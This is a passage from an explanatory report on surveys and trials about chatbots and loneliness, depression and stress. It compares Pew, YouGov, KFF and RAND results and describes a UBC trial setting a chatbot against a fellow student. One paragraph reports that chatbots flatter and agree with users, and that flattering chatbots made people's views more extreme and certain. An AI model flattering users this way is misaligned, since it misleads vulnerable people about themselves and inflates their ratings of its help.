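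Asian adults still used AI more and were more optimistic about it after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education, so differences in education and income do not fully explain the gap. This adjustment applies to the February questions about AI in general. Kikuchi and colleagues cite this wider pattern as background to the June result, but they give no adjusted figures for loneliness, depression or stress.

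Age is not a promising explanation for Asian adults' answers either, because no age group leaned towards "help" on any of the three questions. Greater familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to explain them. Adults under 30 had heard about as much about chatbots as Asian adults had, and nearly as many used them, but they were the age group most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people. Relatively few people in either group were unsure, so familiarity may help people form an opinion without determining which one.

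Asian adults' optimism also has limits. About six in ten told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly, similar to the shares of White and Hispanic adults who said so. Asian adults were also divided on AI's effect on society, with 30% positive and 24% negative, a difference within the margin of error.

### Black adults' uncertainty

Black adults were the most likely to say they were not sure, at 34% on loneliness, 40% on depression and 36% on stress. They were clearly more likely to say so than Asian adults, by 11 to 13 points, and probably more likely than Hispanic adults. The gap with White adults was six points on loneliness and depression, about the margin of error for that gap, and three points on stress.

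That last comparison is weak evidence on its own, but the February survey had a similar result. Asked how AI would affect them personally, 27% of Black adults were not sure, compared with 18% of White adults, a nine-point gap with a margin of error of about five points. Lower use does not explain the gap, since almost equal shares of Black and White adults used chatbots (49% and 46%) and had heard a lot about them (44% and 41%). Pew did not ask people why they were unsure, and a different kind of study would be needed to find out whether the reason is trust, experience with health care or something else.

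### Gender, education and income

Kikuchi and colleagues found modest or no differences by gender, education or income, and did not publish those breakdowns for this question. The result for gender is a little surprising, because women are more negative about AI in general. In February, 17% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally and 33% expected a negative one, while Gottfried and colleagues found men evenly split.

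Small differences could still exist. The June survey has margins of error of 4.0 points for upper-income adults and 3.6 for lower-income adults, so a gap between them of less than about five points on any one answer could be due to chance. Roughly the same threshold applies when comparing people with postgraduate degrees and people who did not go beyond high school.

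## What other polls have found about chatbots and mental health

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and mental health since at least 2022, usually with questions quite different from those in Pew's June 2026 survey. Most got more negative answers than positive ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the question is worded. Between 2025 and 2026, young adults became more worried about AI's effect on mental health and also more comfortable with the idea of an AI therapist.

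### Pew's questions in December 2022

Between 12 and 18 December 2022, Pew asked 11,004 members of its panel whether they would want to use an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. According to Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), 79% would not and 20% would. People were less negative about other medical uses of AI. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported from the same survey that 65% would want AI to help check them for skin cancer, while 59% would not want a surgical robot that runs on AI.

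Unfamiliarity explains only part of this reluctance. Among people who had heard of mental health chatbots, 71% still would not want one. By contrast, half of those who had heard of AI surgical robots would want one for their own operation.

Pew also asked who should be able to use these chatbots. The most common answer, from 46%, was only people who are also seeing a therapist. Another 28% said nobody should be able to, and 23% said anyone should. In total, 69% would let at least some people use one, though only 20% wanted one for themselves.

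The 79% should not be read as an early version of the June 2026 result, mainly because someone who would rather talk to a person can turn down a chatbot without believing that it hurts anybody. The answer options also make the results harder to compare. In 2022 almost everyone said they would or would not want a chatbot, whereas in 2026 about three in ten chose "not sure".

Respondents in 2022 were also judging a different technology. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks before the survey began, so few people could have tried it for emotional support. Pew's report described products that offered mindfulness check-ins and "automated conversations", and linked to a New York Times article about Woebot, an app that mostly led users through replies its staff had written in advance. Some people who had never heard of such products may have pictured the bots that answer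 customer complaints.

### YouGov on concern and comfort

The polling company YouGov ran two online surveys of about 1,100 adult citizens each between 31 March and 5 April 2026. It found that 43% were very concerned that AI could make mental health problems worse, up from 35% in June 2025. The share rose from 29% to 45% among adults under 30 and from 37% to 50% among those aged 45 to 64. Women were more likely than men to be very concerned (48% versus 38%).

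YouGov's 43% is close to the 39% who told Pew that chatbots hurt lonely people, but YouGov asked about a possible harm, while Pew asked people to weigh harm against good. A person could therefore be very concerned and still answer "help". YouGov also asked about AI in general, so some people may have been thinking of social media feeds, faked images or losing a job.

YouGov separately asked how comfortable people would be working with an AI therapist instead of seeing a therapist in person. Two-thirds (66%) said they would be uncomfortable, including 49% who would be very uncomfortable, and 23% said they would be comfortable. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to say they would be comfortable (37% compared with 20%). In August 2025, only 23% of under-30s had said so.

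In the 2026 surveys, 55% of Americans said AI was worse at therapy than a professional, 14% said it was about equal and 10% said it was better. Half expected it to still be worse in ten years.

In another YouGov poll, of 1,502 adults in August 2025, 53% picked a lack of human understanding or emotional nuance as a risk of AI mental health tools, 50% picked inaccurate or harmful advice, and 49% picked privacy or data security. The first and third are reasons to avoid a chatbot, but they don't necessarily mean that using one leaves people worse off.

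### How concern and willingness can rise together

Young adults became more worried about AI and mental health while warming to the idea of an AI therapist, but the question about worry concerned AI's effects on people in general, and the one about therapy concerned the respondent's own comfort. A 24-year-old may find it easy to confide in a chatbot and still worry about a friend who talks to one all night. The phrase "AI therapist" also suggests a product built for the purpose, while the question about worry covered every kind of AI.

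The two increases may also have come from different people. In 2025, 29% of under-30s were very concerned and 23% were comfortable, so at least 48% were neither. In 2026 the shares were 45% and 37%, so as few as 18% may have been neither. Young adults may have become more divided, but YouGov's published percentages don't show how many were both very concerned and comfortable.

Experience with chatbots could raise both figures. Pew Research Center found that 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot as of August 2024, and that 51% said they use one as of June 2026. As chatbots become more common, confiding in one may seem less strange, but more people may also encounter or hear about their failings. News of deaths linked to chatbots may have added to the concern. YouGov did not test any of these explanations.

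The polling method may also partly explain the changes. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whose members may be unusually comfortable with chatbots, and weighting by age, race, education and past voting would not necessarily correct for that. The finding that 23% would be comfortable with an AI therapist is therefore less reliable than a figure from a randomly recruited panel.

Changes over time are more trustworthy if YouGov kept the wording and method the same, because a constant bias largely cancels out when comparing two surveys. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for each of its 2026 surveys. If the 2025 surveys were about as precise, the margin for a change from 2025 to 2026 is about six points, so the eight-point rise in concern is probably real. If under-30s made up a fifth of each sample, the margin for a change in their answers would be roughly 12 points. Their 16-point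 rise in concern exceeds that, and their 14-point rise in comfort narrowly does.

Careless respondents who say yes to everything could explain why concern and comfort both rose, but only if there were many more of them than in 2025. Only 10% of under-30s told YouGov in 2026 that they could definitely or probably have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Even if all of them were answering carelessly, they could not account for all of either increase.

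### The reversal among young adults on patient outcomes

Pew's randomly recruited panel also shows young adults turning more negative, on a related subject. In December 2022 and again in June 2026, Pew asked whether using AI for things like diagnosing disease and recommending treatments would make patients' health better or worse. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* compares the answers of the youngest and oldest adults:

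| | Better, 2022 | Worse, 2022 | Better, 2026 | Worse, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 18–29 | 44 | 29 | 31 | 45 |
| Ages 65 and over | 34 | 33 | 42 | 26 |

In less than four years, adults under 30 went from favoring "better" by 15 points to favoring "worse" by 14. The oldest adults moved the other way, from an even split to favoring "better" by 16 points. These shifts are far too large to be due to chance, but they largely cancelled out, so the national figures barely changed.

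The difference between the two surveys' results for under-30s is much more likely to come from many people changing their minds than from new people entering the age group. Roughly three in ten of those aged 18 to 29 in June 2026 had been too young for the 2022 survey. If the others still held the views that under-30s had in 2022, more than eight in ten of the newcomers would have had to answer "worse" to produce the 2026 figure.

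This question was about AI in medical care, not chatbots. In the same June survey, the oldest adults leaned towards AI improving patients' health, but they were four times as likely to say that chatbots hurt people with depression as to say that chatbots help them. Their doubts about chatbots for depression are therefore not simply a dislike of AI in medicine. They may trust a doctor to check what the AI suggests, whereas a depressed person using a chatbot may have nobody to check it.

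### AI and people's relationships

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) covers a closely related question that Pew asked 5,023 adults in June 2025, a year before its question about chatbots and loneliness. Half said AI will worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, 5% said it will improve that ability and 25% said it will do neither. Of those who expected a change, about 91% thought it would be for the worse. On chatbots and loneliness, about 67% of those who took a side in 2026 said "hurt".

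The gap makes sense, because a chatbot can comfort a lonely person without making anyone better at friendship. The 2025 question left out comfort. It also covered everyone, including people who would never turn to a chatbot for company, and every use of AI, from dating apps to homework.

Young adults were again more pessimistic than older adults. Pew Research Center found that 58% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships, compared with 40% of those 65 and over, who were more likely to be unsure.

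An October 2025 survey by the research company SSRS and the Project Liberty Institute had similar results. In Edison Research's *Majority of 18-29-Year-Olds Believe AI Hurts Our Ability to Connect with Others* (2025), 56% of all adults and 61% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on relationships. People who use AI regularly seem to worry too. Project Liberty's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* reports that 53% of daily AI users thought it would make people worse at forming relationships, and 12% thought it would make them better.

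Despite pessimism about relationships, 46% of people in Pew's 2025 survey said AI should play at least a small role in providing mental health support. That is much higher than the 20% who wanted a chatbot for themselves in 2022, but "at least a small role" could include software that helps a therapist take notes.

### Other questions about help and harm

The poll closest to Pew's in format came from KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy. In 2024 it asked whether AI was doing more to help or to hurt people trying to find accurate health information and advice online. Most respondents (55%) were unsure, and the rest were split almost evenly between "help" (21%) and "hurt" (23%). Among under-30s, 31% said "help", 30% said "hurt" and 38% were unsure.

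KFF asked about AI in general, and about information rather than comfort or company. The near tie suggests that Americans do not automatically choose "hurt" when a poll offers "help" or "hurt". But the poll is two years older than Pew's, and attitudes to AI may have worsened since, so the difference in subject may not explain the whole gap between the two polls.

KFF also published results for people who had used or interacted with AI, which Pew has not done for its own question. Among these people, 30% said "help" and 21% said "hurt". They made up 64% of the public, which implies that about 5% of everyone else said "help", about 27% said "hurt" and about two-thirds were unsure. If opinion on emotional support follows the same pattern, much of the negative lean in Pew's national figures comes from people who don't use chatbots. The pattern may differ, though, given how negative daily users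 are about AI and relationships.

Other pollsters have asked whether AI as a whole does good or harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while 9% believe it does more good than harm. The other 52% said it does equal amounts of both, an answer Pew did not offer when it asked about chatbots. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share answering "more harm" rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

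Wording can change a poll's result even when people are asked about their own lives. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans said AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026). A month earlier, Pew had asked what effect AI would have on people personally over the next 20 years, and only 31% expected a negative effect, while 23% expected a positive one (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). Pew asked about a much longer period and let people say they were not sure.

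### Estimates of willingness from 11% to 35%

Poll results also vary on how many people would turn to a chatbot themselves. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 35% saying they would be willing to talk to a chatbot rather than a professional if they were struggling. Morning Consult surveyed 2,201 adults for that poll in April 2026. Earlier that month, YouGov found that only 23% were comfortable with an AI therapist.

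Two polls from 2025 produced much lower figures. The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a patient advocacy group, reported that 12% of adults in a survey of 2,046 thought they were likely to use a chatbot for mental health treatment or therapy in the next six months (NAMI/Ipsos, 2025). In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 11% were open to using AI tools for mental health.

Most of the gap between 12% and 35% probably comes from the wording. NAMI and Ipsos asked for a prediction, and most people do not expect to need treatment in any given six months. In the psychiatrists' question, respondents imagined they were already struggling, and "talk to" is a smaller commitment than "treatment or therapy". The polls were also five months apart, so willingness may have grown, but these figures can't show that it did.

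The psychiatrists' poll also found both willingness to use a chatbot and worry about others using one. Thirty-five percent would talk to a chatbot themselves, while 58% were concerned about children using one for mental health.

In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 55% said they would trust only a human healthcare provider, not an AI agent, for emotional support. 32% said the same about dietary advice, and 63% about adjusting their medicines. Respondents ticked items on a list, so the 45% who didn't tick emotional support may include people who gave it little thought.

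KFF (2026) found that 62% of adults who had used AI for mental health advice in the past year trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of other adults. These figures imply that about 23% of all adults trust it that much. People who trust AI are more likely to try it, so the gap does not prove that using it builds trust.

### Where the polls agree

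The table lists Pew's result on loneliness alongside some of the other results. The last column gives the negative answers as a percentage of negative and positive answers combined.

| Poll | Subject | Negative | Positive | Negative among those taking a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | AI and people's ability to form relationships | 50 | 5 | 91 |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | AI compared with professional therapists | 55 | 10 | 85 |
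| Gallup, 2026 | Harm and good from AI overall | 39 | 9 | 81 |
| Pew Research Center, December 2022 | Wanting a chatbot for one's own mental health | 79 | 20 | 80 |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Comfort with an AI therapist | 66 | 23 | 74 |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | Chatbots and people seeking support with loneliness | 39 | 19 | 67 |
| KFF, 2024 | AI and people seeking health information | 23 | 21 | 52 |

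Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row of the table, in both random samples and opt-in panels, so the negative lean in Pew's survey is not just a product of its wording or its panel. Pew's result is one of the milder ones by this measure. Americans are more negative when comparing AI with a professional therapist, and more negative still about AI's effect on human relationships. Some results left out of the table are less negative. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found opinion about AI's effect on patients' health evenly split, with 37% saying "better" and 36% "worse". Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) found a slightly positive balance when people judged the effect on their own loneliness, with 10% saying chatbots had made it better and 5% worse.

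The polls agree less about age. Young adults are more negative than older adults about AI's effect on society and relationships, and since 2022 the same has become true of patient outcomes. But young adults are also the most comfortable with an AI therapist. In 2026 they were about as concerned as everyone else about AI worsening mental health problems, and people aged 45 to 64 were, if anything, slightly more concerned.

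Polls also differ on how much concern about AI has grown. Between 2025 and 2026, negative answers rose by eight points in YouGov's and Gallup's surveys and by 11 in Quinnipiac's. The American Psychiatric Association recorded a nine-point rise in anxiety about the impact of emerging technology, including AI. Yet the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose only from 50% to 52%. This may be partly because people who were already more concerned than excited can become more worried without changing their answer to Pew, while in YouGov's survey they would move into the "very concerned" group. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Gallup's question also has a middle answer and Gallup still found a clear rise.

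## What people who use chatbots for support say about them

About one in ten American adults uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Most people who have asked AI about their mental health are satisfied with the answers, though few are very satisfied. Roughly three-quarters of chatbot users in general say chatbots have had no effect on their own happiness, relationships or loneliness. The public was more negative in June 2026, when twice as many adults said that chatbots hurt lonely people as said that they help.

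### How many people use chatbots for support

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 2,605 chatbot users whether they ever use one "for emotional support or advice". One in five said yes, or 10% of all adults. Another use, companionship, was reported by 8% of users, or 4% of adults. Younger adults are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of adults under 30 do so, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over.

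Other polls from the same spring give anything from 6% to 25%, depending on what the pollster asked about.

| Poll | Use of chatbots or AI | % of adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | Therapy | 6 |
| YouGov | Conversation for companionship | 14 |
| YouGov | Advice on a personal matter | 25 |
| Pew Research Center | Companionship | 4 |
| Pew Research Center | Emotional support or advice | 10 |
| KFF | Talking through personal mental health concerns, past year | 9 |
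| KFF | Any mental health information or advice, past year | 16 |

Much of this spread comes from how the questions were worded. Even among respondents drawn from one panel within a week, YouGov found that four times as many had asked AI for advice on a personal matter as had used it for therapy. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to get through a breakup is getting personal advice and perhaps emotional support, but few people would call it therapy.

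KFF's 16% is higher than Pew's 10% partly because it covers more activities. It includes people who looked up symptoms or compared treatments, which a person can do without seeking comfort. When KFF asked about particular uses, 11% of adults said they had sought advice or coping skills and 9% said they had talked through their concerns as they might with a companion, both close to Pew's figure.

YouGov's figure for companionship is more than three times Pew's, although both pollsters used that word. YouGov asked what people had done, so a single conversation would count, while Pew asked what they "ever use" chatbots for, which sounds more like a habit. YouGov's use of an opt-in panel may also contribute to the gap.

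Headlines can make use look more common by counting only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help. The comparable Pew figure is the 20% of chatbot users, not the 10% of adults.

Estimates for young adults are higher and vary just as much. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for mental health information in the past year. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that 34% of 1,500 surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once, and 27% had done so in the past month. Daily use was rare, at 3.6%, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026).

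### Teenagers and young adults in the RAND survey

The research organisation RAND has the most detailed figures on people too young for most polls. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, published in JAMA Pediatrics, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. The respondents came from households on a RAND panel that recruits adults at random by address. The researchers asked whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The question avoided clinical terms so that a 12-year-old could follow it.

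About one in five young people (19.2%), or about eight million, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The rate was 25.0% among girls and young women and 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21. Only 43% of those who had asked for such advice did so at least once a month, and 6% did so daily or almost daily.

An earlier survey by the same team put the figure at 13.1%. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* dates that survey to February and March 2025, so use appears to have grown by almost half in under a year. The true growth is less certain because the earlier questions were worded slightly differently and some respondents came from a second panel.

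McBain and colleagues found that 63% of these young people had told nobody about their chatbot use, 28% had told a friend and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot, but based on the published rates, about 70% of those who had asked one had not talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months.

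### Satisfaction and trust

In KFF's poll, 85% of people who had used AI for mental health advice in the past year were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, but only 27% were very satisfied. RAND's results were similar. Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice, 92% found it helpful, with 25% calling it very helpful and 67% somewhat helpful.

Both results come from small samples. KFF interviewed 234 people who used chatbots for mental health, which gives a margin of error of eight points. RAND's figures come from about 184 users, and 42% of the young people invited did not complete the survey. The broad finding that most users are mildly positive would hold despite errors of that size, but most comparisons between groups of users would not.

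The answer options matter more than the sample sizes because neither survey measured harm. RAND offered "very helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", so teenagers could not report that a chatbot had made them feel worse. KFF asked about satisfaction with the quality of the responses, but a person can be satisfied with an answer that turns out to be bad for them. Neither result can be compared with Pew's finding that 36% of adults say chatbots hurt people with depression.

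Among KFF's respondents who used chatbots for mental health, 85% were satisfied, but only 62% trusted the chatbots. Among other adults, 16% trusted them. At least 23% of the users were therefore satisfied with answers from a source they did not much trust. People may value a chatbot for a quick suggestion or a chance to put a worry into words, neither of which requires much trust in its facts. A Pew survey published in April 2026 found a similar pattern for health questions in general. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly half of those who rated the chatbots found them very convenient, but only 18% found them extremely or very accurate.

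KFF also found that 42% of people who had used AI for mental health later saw a mental health professional. Among people who had used it for physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider.

The 58% who saw nobody could be a sign of harm or of success. Some may have had a passing worry that a few suggestions settled. Others may have needed treatment and been unable to get it, with or without a chatbot. KFF did not ask whether people skipped treatment because the chatbot seemed good enough, which would be the troubling case. The 42% who did see someone are not evidence that chatbots steer people towards care, since some may already have been seeing a therapist.

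### Why people turn to a chatbot

KFF found that the most common major reason people gave for using AI for health was wanting quick or immediate information or support, cited by 65%. It also found that 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately.

A sizeable minority of AI health users said cost or lack of access to other help was a major reason they turned to AI. The next table gives the percentages.

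| | All users | Under 30 | Income under $40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19 | 29 | 32 |
| No regular provider, or could not get an appointment | 18 | 38 | 25 |

These reasons come from all respondents who had used AI for physical or mental health, so they may not exactly describe people seeking emotional support. But judging by KFF's totals, about four-fifths of those who used AI for mental health also used it for physical health.

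Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Uninsured people tend to be younger, which may explain part of the gap. Use was also higher among Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) than among White adults (12%), who were the most negative group in Pew's June survey.

The survey of 18-to-24-year-olds asked specifically about mental health. Respondents most often said they used a chatbot because it was always available, according to PhillyVoice, followed by feeling less judged than when talking to people. They mostly wanted advice, coping strategies or information about their situation, and many also used chatbots to discuss their feelings or vent.

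Users who lack a provider or cannot pay for one are comparing a chatbot with no professional help. Some of Pew's respondents may have been comparing it with a good therapist, which is a higher standard.

### Effects on happiness, relationships and loneliness

Pew came closer to the question of help and harm in February 2026, when it asked chatbot users whether using chatbots helps or hurts various parts of their lives. Respondents could say that it helped or hurt a lot or a little, or did neither. In May 2026, Verasight asked 496 adults how chatbots had affected how lonely they felt. Verasight's published results include the 40% who had never used a chatbot, but the table excludes them so that all the percentages describe users.

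| Effect on | Helps, or better | Neither, or no change | Hurts, or worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How productive they are (Pew) | 61 | 29 | 9 |
| How informed they are (Pew) | 58 | 32 | 10 |
| How happy they are (Pew) | 16 | 74 | 9 |
| Their relationships (Pew) | 13 | 72 | 15 |
| Their loneliness (Verasight) | 17 | 75 | 8 |

Most users think chatbots make them more productive and better informed, and few notice any effect on their emotional lives. More users said chatbots help their happiness than said they hurt it, by seven points, well beyond the margin of error of about two. Slightly more said chatbots hurt their relationships than said they help, but the gap was two points and could be chance. Answers about relationships did not differ much by age, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although young adults are far more pessimistic than older ones about what AI will do to people's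 relationships in general.

Few users reported strong effects in either direction. Pew found that 4% of users thought chatbots helped their happiness a lot and 3% thought they hurt it a lot. In the Verasight poll, about 5% of users said their loneliness was much better and between 2% and 3% said it was much worse. That last figure represents about seven people, too few to show much more than that such users exist.

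Verasight's results resemble Pew's on happiness, which is mildly reassuring because Verasight's poll was small. The poll took place on a single day, and its panel mixes randomly recruited members with people reached through targeted online recruitment. The share who answered "better" exceeded the share who answered "worse" by only slightly more than the poll's margin of error.

The main weakness of both polls is that they covered all chatbot users. Four in five of the users in Pew's survey do not use chatbots for emotional support, and someone who uses Copilot for spreadsheets would naturally say that it does nothing for her friendships. Pew has not published separate answers for those who do seek support, and the totals barely limit what those answers could be. The share of support users who reported less happiness could be anywhere from zero, if everyone who gave that answer was a non-support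 user, to 45%, if everyone who gave it was a support user. The share who reported greater happiness could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

The results on happiness help in interpreting the RAND and KFF figures. Large majorities call a chatbot's advice at least somewhat helpful when nearly every answer option is positive, but three-quarters of users choose "neither" when a poll asks about happiness and offers that option. Both can be true of the same person, such as a student who finds a chatbot's tips on exam nerves somewhat helpful but is no happier a month later.

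### Why users and the public can disagree

These surveys put different questions to different groups than Pew's June survey did. In June, Pew asked all adults to weigh help against harm for people who seek support from chatbots. KFF and RAND asked people who had sought advice whether they liked what they got, and Pew and Verasight asked chatbot users of all kinds about themselves. The contrast in results could have several causes and does not prove that either side is mistaken.

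Users are a self-selected group, because people who expect to benefit are more likely to start and those who dislike the experience can stop. This affects Pew's February results most, because Pew questioned only current users. RAND counted anyone who had ever sought a chatbot's advice as a user, and KFF counted anyone who had done so in the past year, so both groups should include some people who gave up.

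Surveys also tend to miss the people who fare worst, so even one that perfectly sampled willing adults would undercount grave harm. People who have died by suicide cannot respond, people in psychiatric hospitals are unlikely to, and severely depressed people at home may ignore the invitation.

Users can also misjudge how a chatbot affects them. People tend to seek support when they feel worst, and many would feel better within days whatever they did, so they may wrongly credit the chatbot. Slow harm is hard to notice. A man who gradually stops phoning his friends may not connect this with his evening conversations with a chatbot, or may think his friends drifted away.

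Flattery could raise the ratings further. McBain and colleagues caution that young people may have found chatbots helpful because chatbots tend to agree with users and praise them, not because the advice was good. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a set of experiments, the third with 1,183 participants, in which talking to a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The experiments concerned opinions and self-image, so they show only that flattery can change how people think. It is unknown whether flattery accounts for much of the 92% in the RAND survey.

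The public rarely sees ordinary use of chatbots for support. Nearly two-thirds of the young people in the RAND survey had told nobody about their use, and YouGov found that only 7% of adults knew someone else who had used AI for therapy. Many people will therefore have heard about chatbots and mental health mainly from the news, which doesn't cover everyday cases such as a chatbot helping someone sleep before an interview.

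### The third-person effect

People may also judge others to be more vulnerable than themselves. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), W. Phillips Davison proposed that people exposed to a persuasive message in the mass media generally expect it to influence others more than themselves. The blog post *The Third Person Effect* quotes one of his examples, from surveys in 1945. Nearly four in five Americans said the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes towards Jews in the United States, but over half of those asked expected other people's attitudes to change.

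The idea would explain how someone could use a chatbot without worry and still think chatbots are bad for people in general. But it does not show which judgment is wrong. Davison asked whether people overestimate the influence on others or underestimate the influence on themselves. If they underestimate the influence on themselves, users' reports of "no effect" are less reliable than answers about people in general.

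In later research, the gap depended on whether people regarded an influence as good or bad. *Social robots are good for me, but better for other people* (Liu and Hancock, 2024) summarises studies in which people thought that advertising influenced them less than it influenced others, but that desirable messages, such as advice to wear a seat belt, influenced them more.

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans and found that people expected to benefit from ChatGPT more than others would. They also thought they were better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently. How much better they thought they were varied with how much they believed they knew about ChatGPT, but not with how much they actually knew. KFF found similar confidence among regular users in a May 2026 poll, where 69% of people who used AI for health at least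 monthly felt able to tell its true health information from false, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never.

Research on social robots, which interact with people according to social rules, has found the reverse. Liu and Hancock asked 816 people recruited online to rate how useful these robots are for themselves and for other people. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 3.56 for other people and 3.01 for oneself, and a second survey confirmed the gap. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of social robots, so they may have been thinking of a product for someone needier than themselves. Many people who don't use companion chatbots could see them the same way, in which case the self–other gap would make the public verdict more favourable.

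Pew's February survey allows a rough comparison for AI as a whole, because the same people judged its effect over the next 20 years on society and on themselves. For society, 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one, a gap of 24 points. For themselves, the gap was eight points. Among adults under 30, the gap was 34 points for society and 17 for themselves. This looks like a third-person effect, the tendency to think others are more affected than oneself, but some of the difference could be reasonable. A retired teacher may expect AI to put many people out of work while knowing that she has no job to lose.

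None of these studies asked people to compare a chatbot's effect on their own loneliness or depression with its effect on someone else's. The third-person effect is therefore only a plausible partial explanation for the public's harsher judgment, and its size and perhaps even its direction are unknown.

### How both could be accurate

Users and the public could both be right if most users notice little effect and a few come to serious harm. If 1,000 people who use chatbots for support answered Pew's question about happiness the way chatbot users in general did, 740 would report no effect, 120 would report being a little happier and 40 much happier, while 60 would report being a little less happy and 30 much less happy.

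If a small change counts as one unit and a large change as three, the gains total 120 + (40 × 3) = 240 units and the losses total 60 + (30 × 3) = 150, so chatbots help on balance by 90 units. If the survey missed two people who were too ill to answer, and the harm to each counts as 50 units, the losses rise to 250. Chatbots then hurt on balance by 10 units, so two people in about 1,000 are enough to reverse the result.

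The weights and the two missing people are invented, and a reader who counts grave harm as 20 units instead of 50 would still conclude that chatbots help. But the example shows how little the existing surveys could reveal about harm this rare. If two in every 1,000 users suffered it and all of them were willing to answer, a random sample of 234 mental health users, the size of KFF's, would have a 63% chance of including none of them. Pew's sample of 2,605 users would include about five, a share that would round to 0% in the published results.

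Grave harm may be much rarer than the public believes, and news coverage may have made people too pessimistic. It is equally possible that harm is common and users fail to notice it. Asking the same people about their own use and about other people's would show how much of the gap between users' and the public's views comes from whose use they are judging. To find out how users fare, researchers have to compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

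## What controlled experiments show for loneliness, depression and stress

Results from randomised trials are more favourable to chatbots than public opinion is, but most of the benefits are short-lived or appear only when chatbots are compared with doing nothing. A friendly chatbot eases loneliness for a while, but longer trials have not found that the relief builds up. Most trials on depression found that chatbots reduced symptoms over several weeks. Evidence on stress is limited.

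### Why random assignment matters

People choose whether to confide in a chatbot, and lonely or depressed people may be the most likely to do so. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, were lonelier than the average student. Replika may have made them lonely, or lonely students may have been more likely to download it. Comparing users with non-users cannot show which explanation is right.

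In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to a chatbot or a comparison group. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them is probably due to the assignment. The result also depends on what the comparison group does, since the same chatbot may do well compared with being on a waiting list but badly compared with talking to a friend.

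To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. This gives an effect size known as Cohen's d:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If a chatbot lowers depression scores by 0.4 standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of its users will score lower than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

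### A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

The most direct test of a chatbot against human company comes from the University of British Columbia (UBC), where Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester. Each day for two weeks, students texted a chatbot named Sam, texted another first-year student picked at random, or wrote one sentence about their day, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The journal group let the researchers see how loneliness changes with a small daily routine alone. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports that the team registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

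Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the researchers instructed it to listen actively, show empathy and be a positive, supportive friend. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam also had a memory, so it could pick up a topic from a few days earlier. Sam used emojis and chatted on Discord, a messaging app popular with students.

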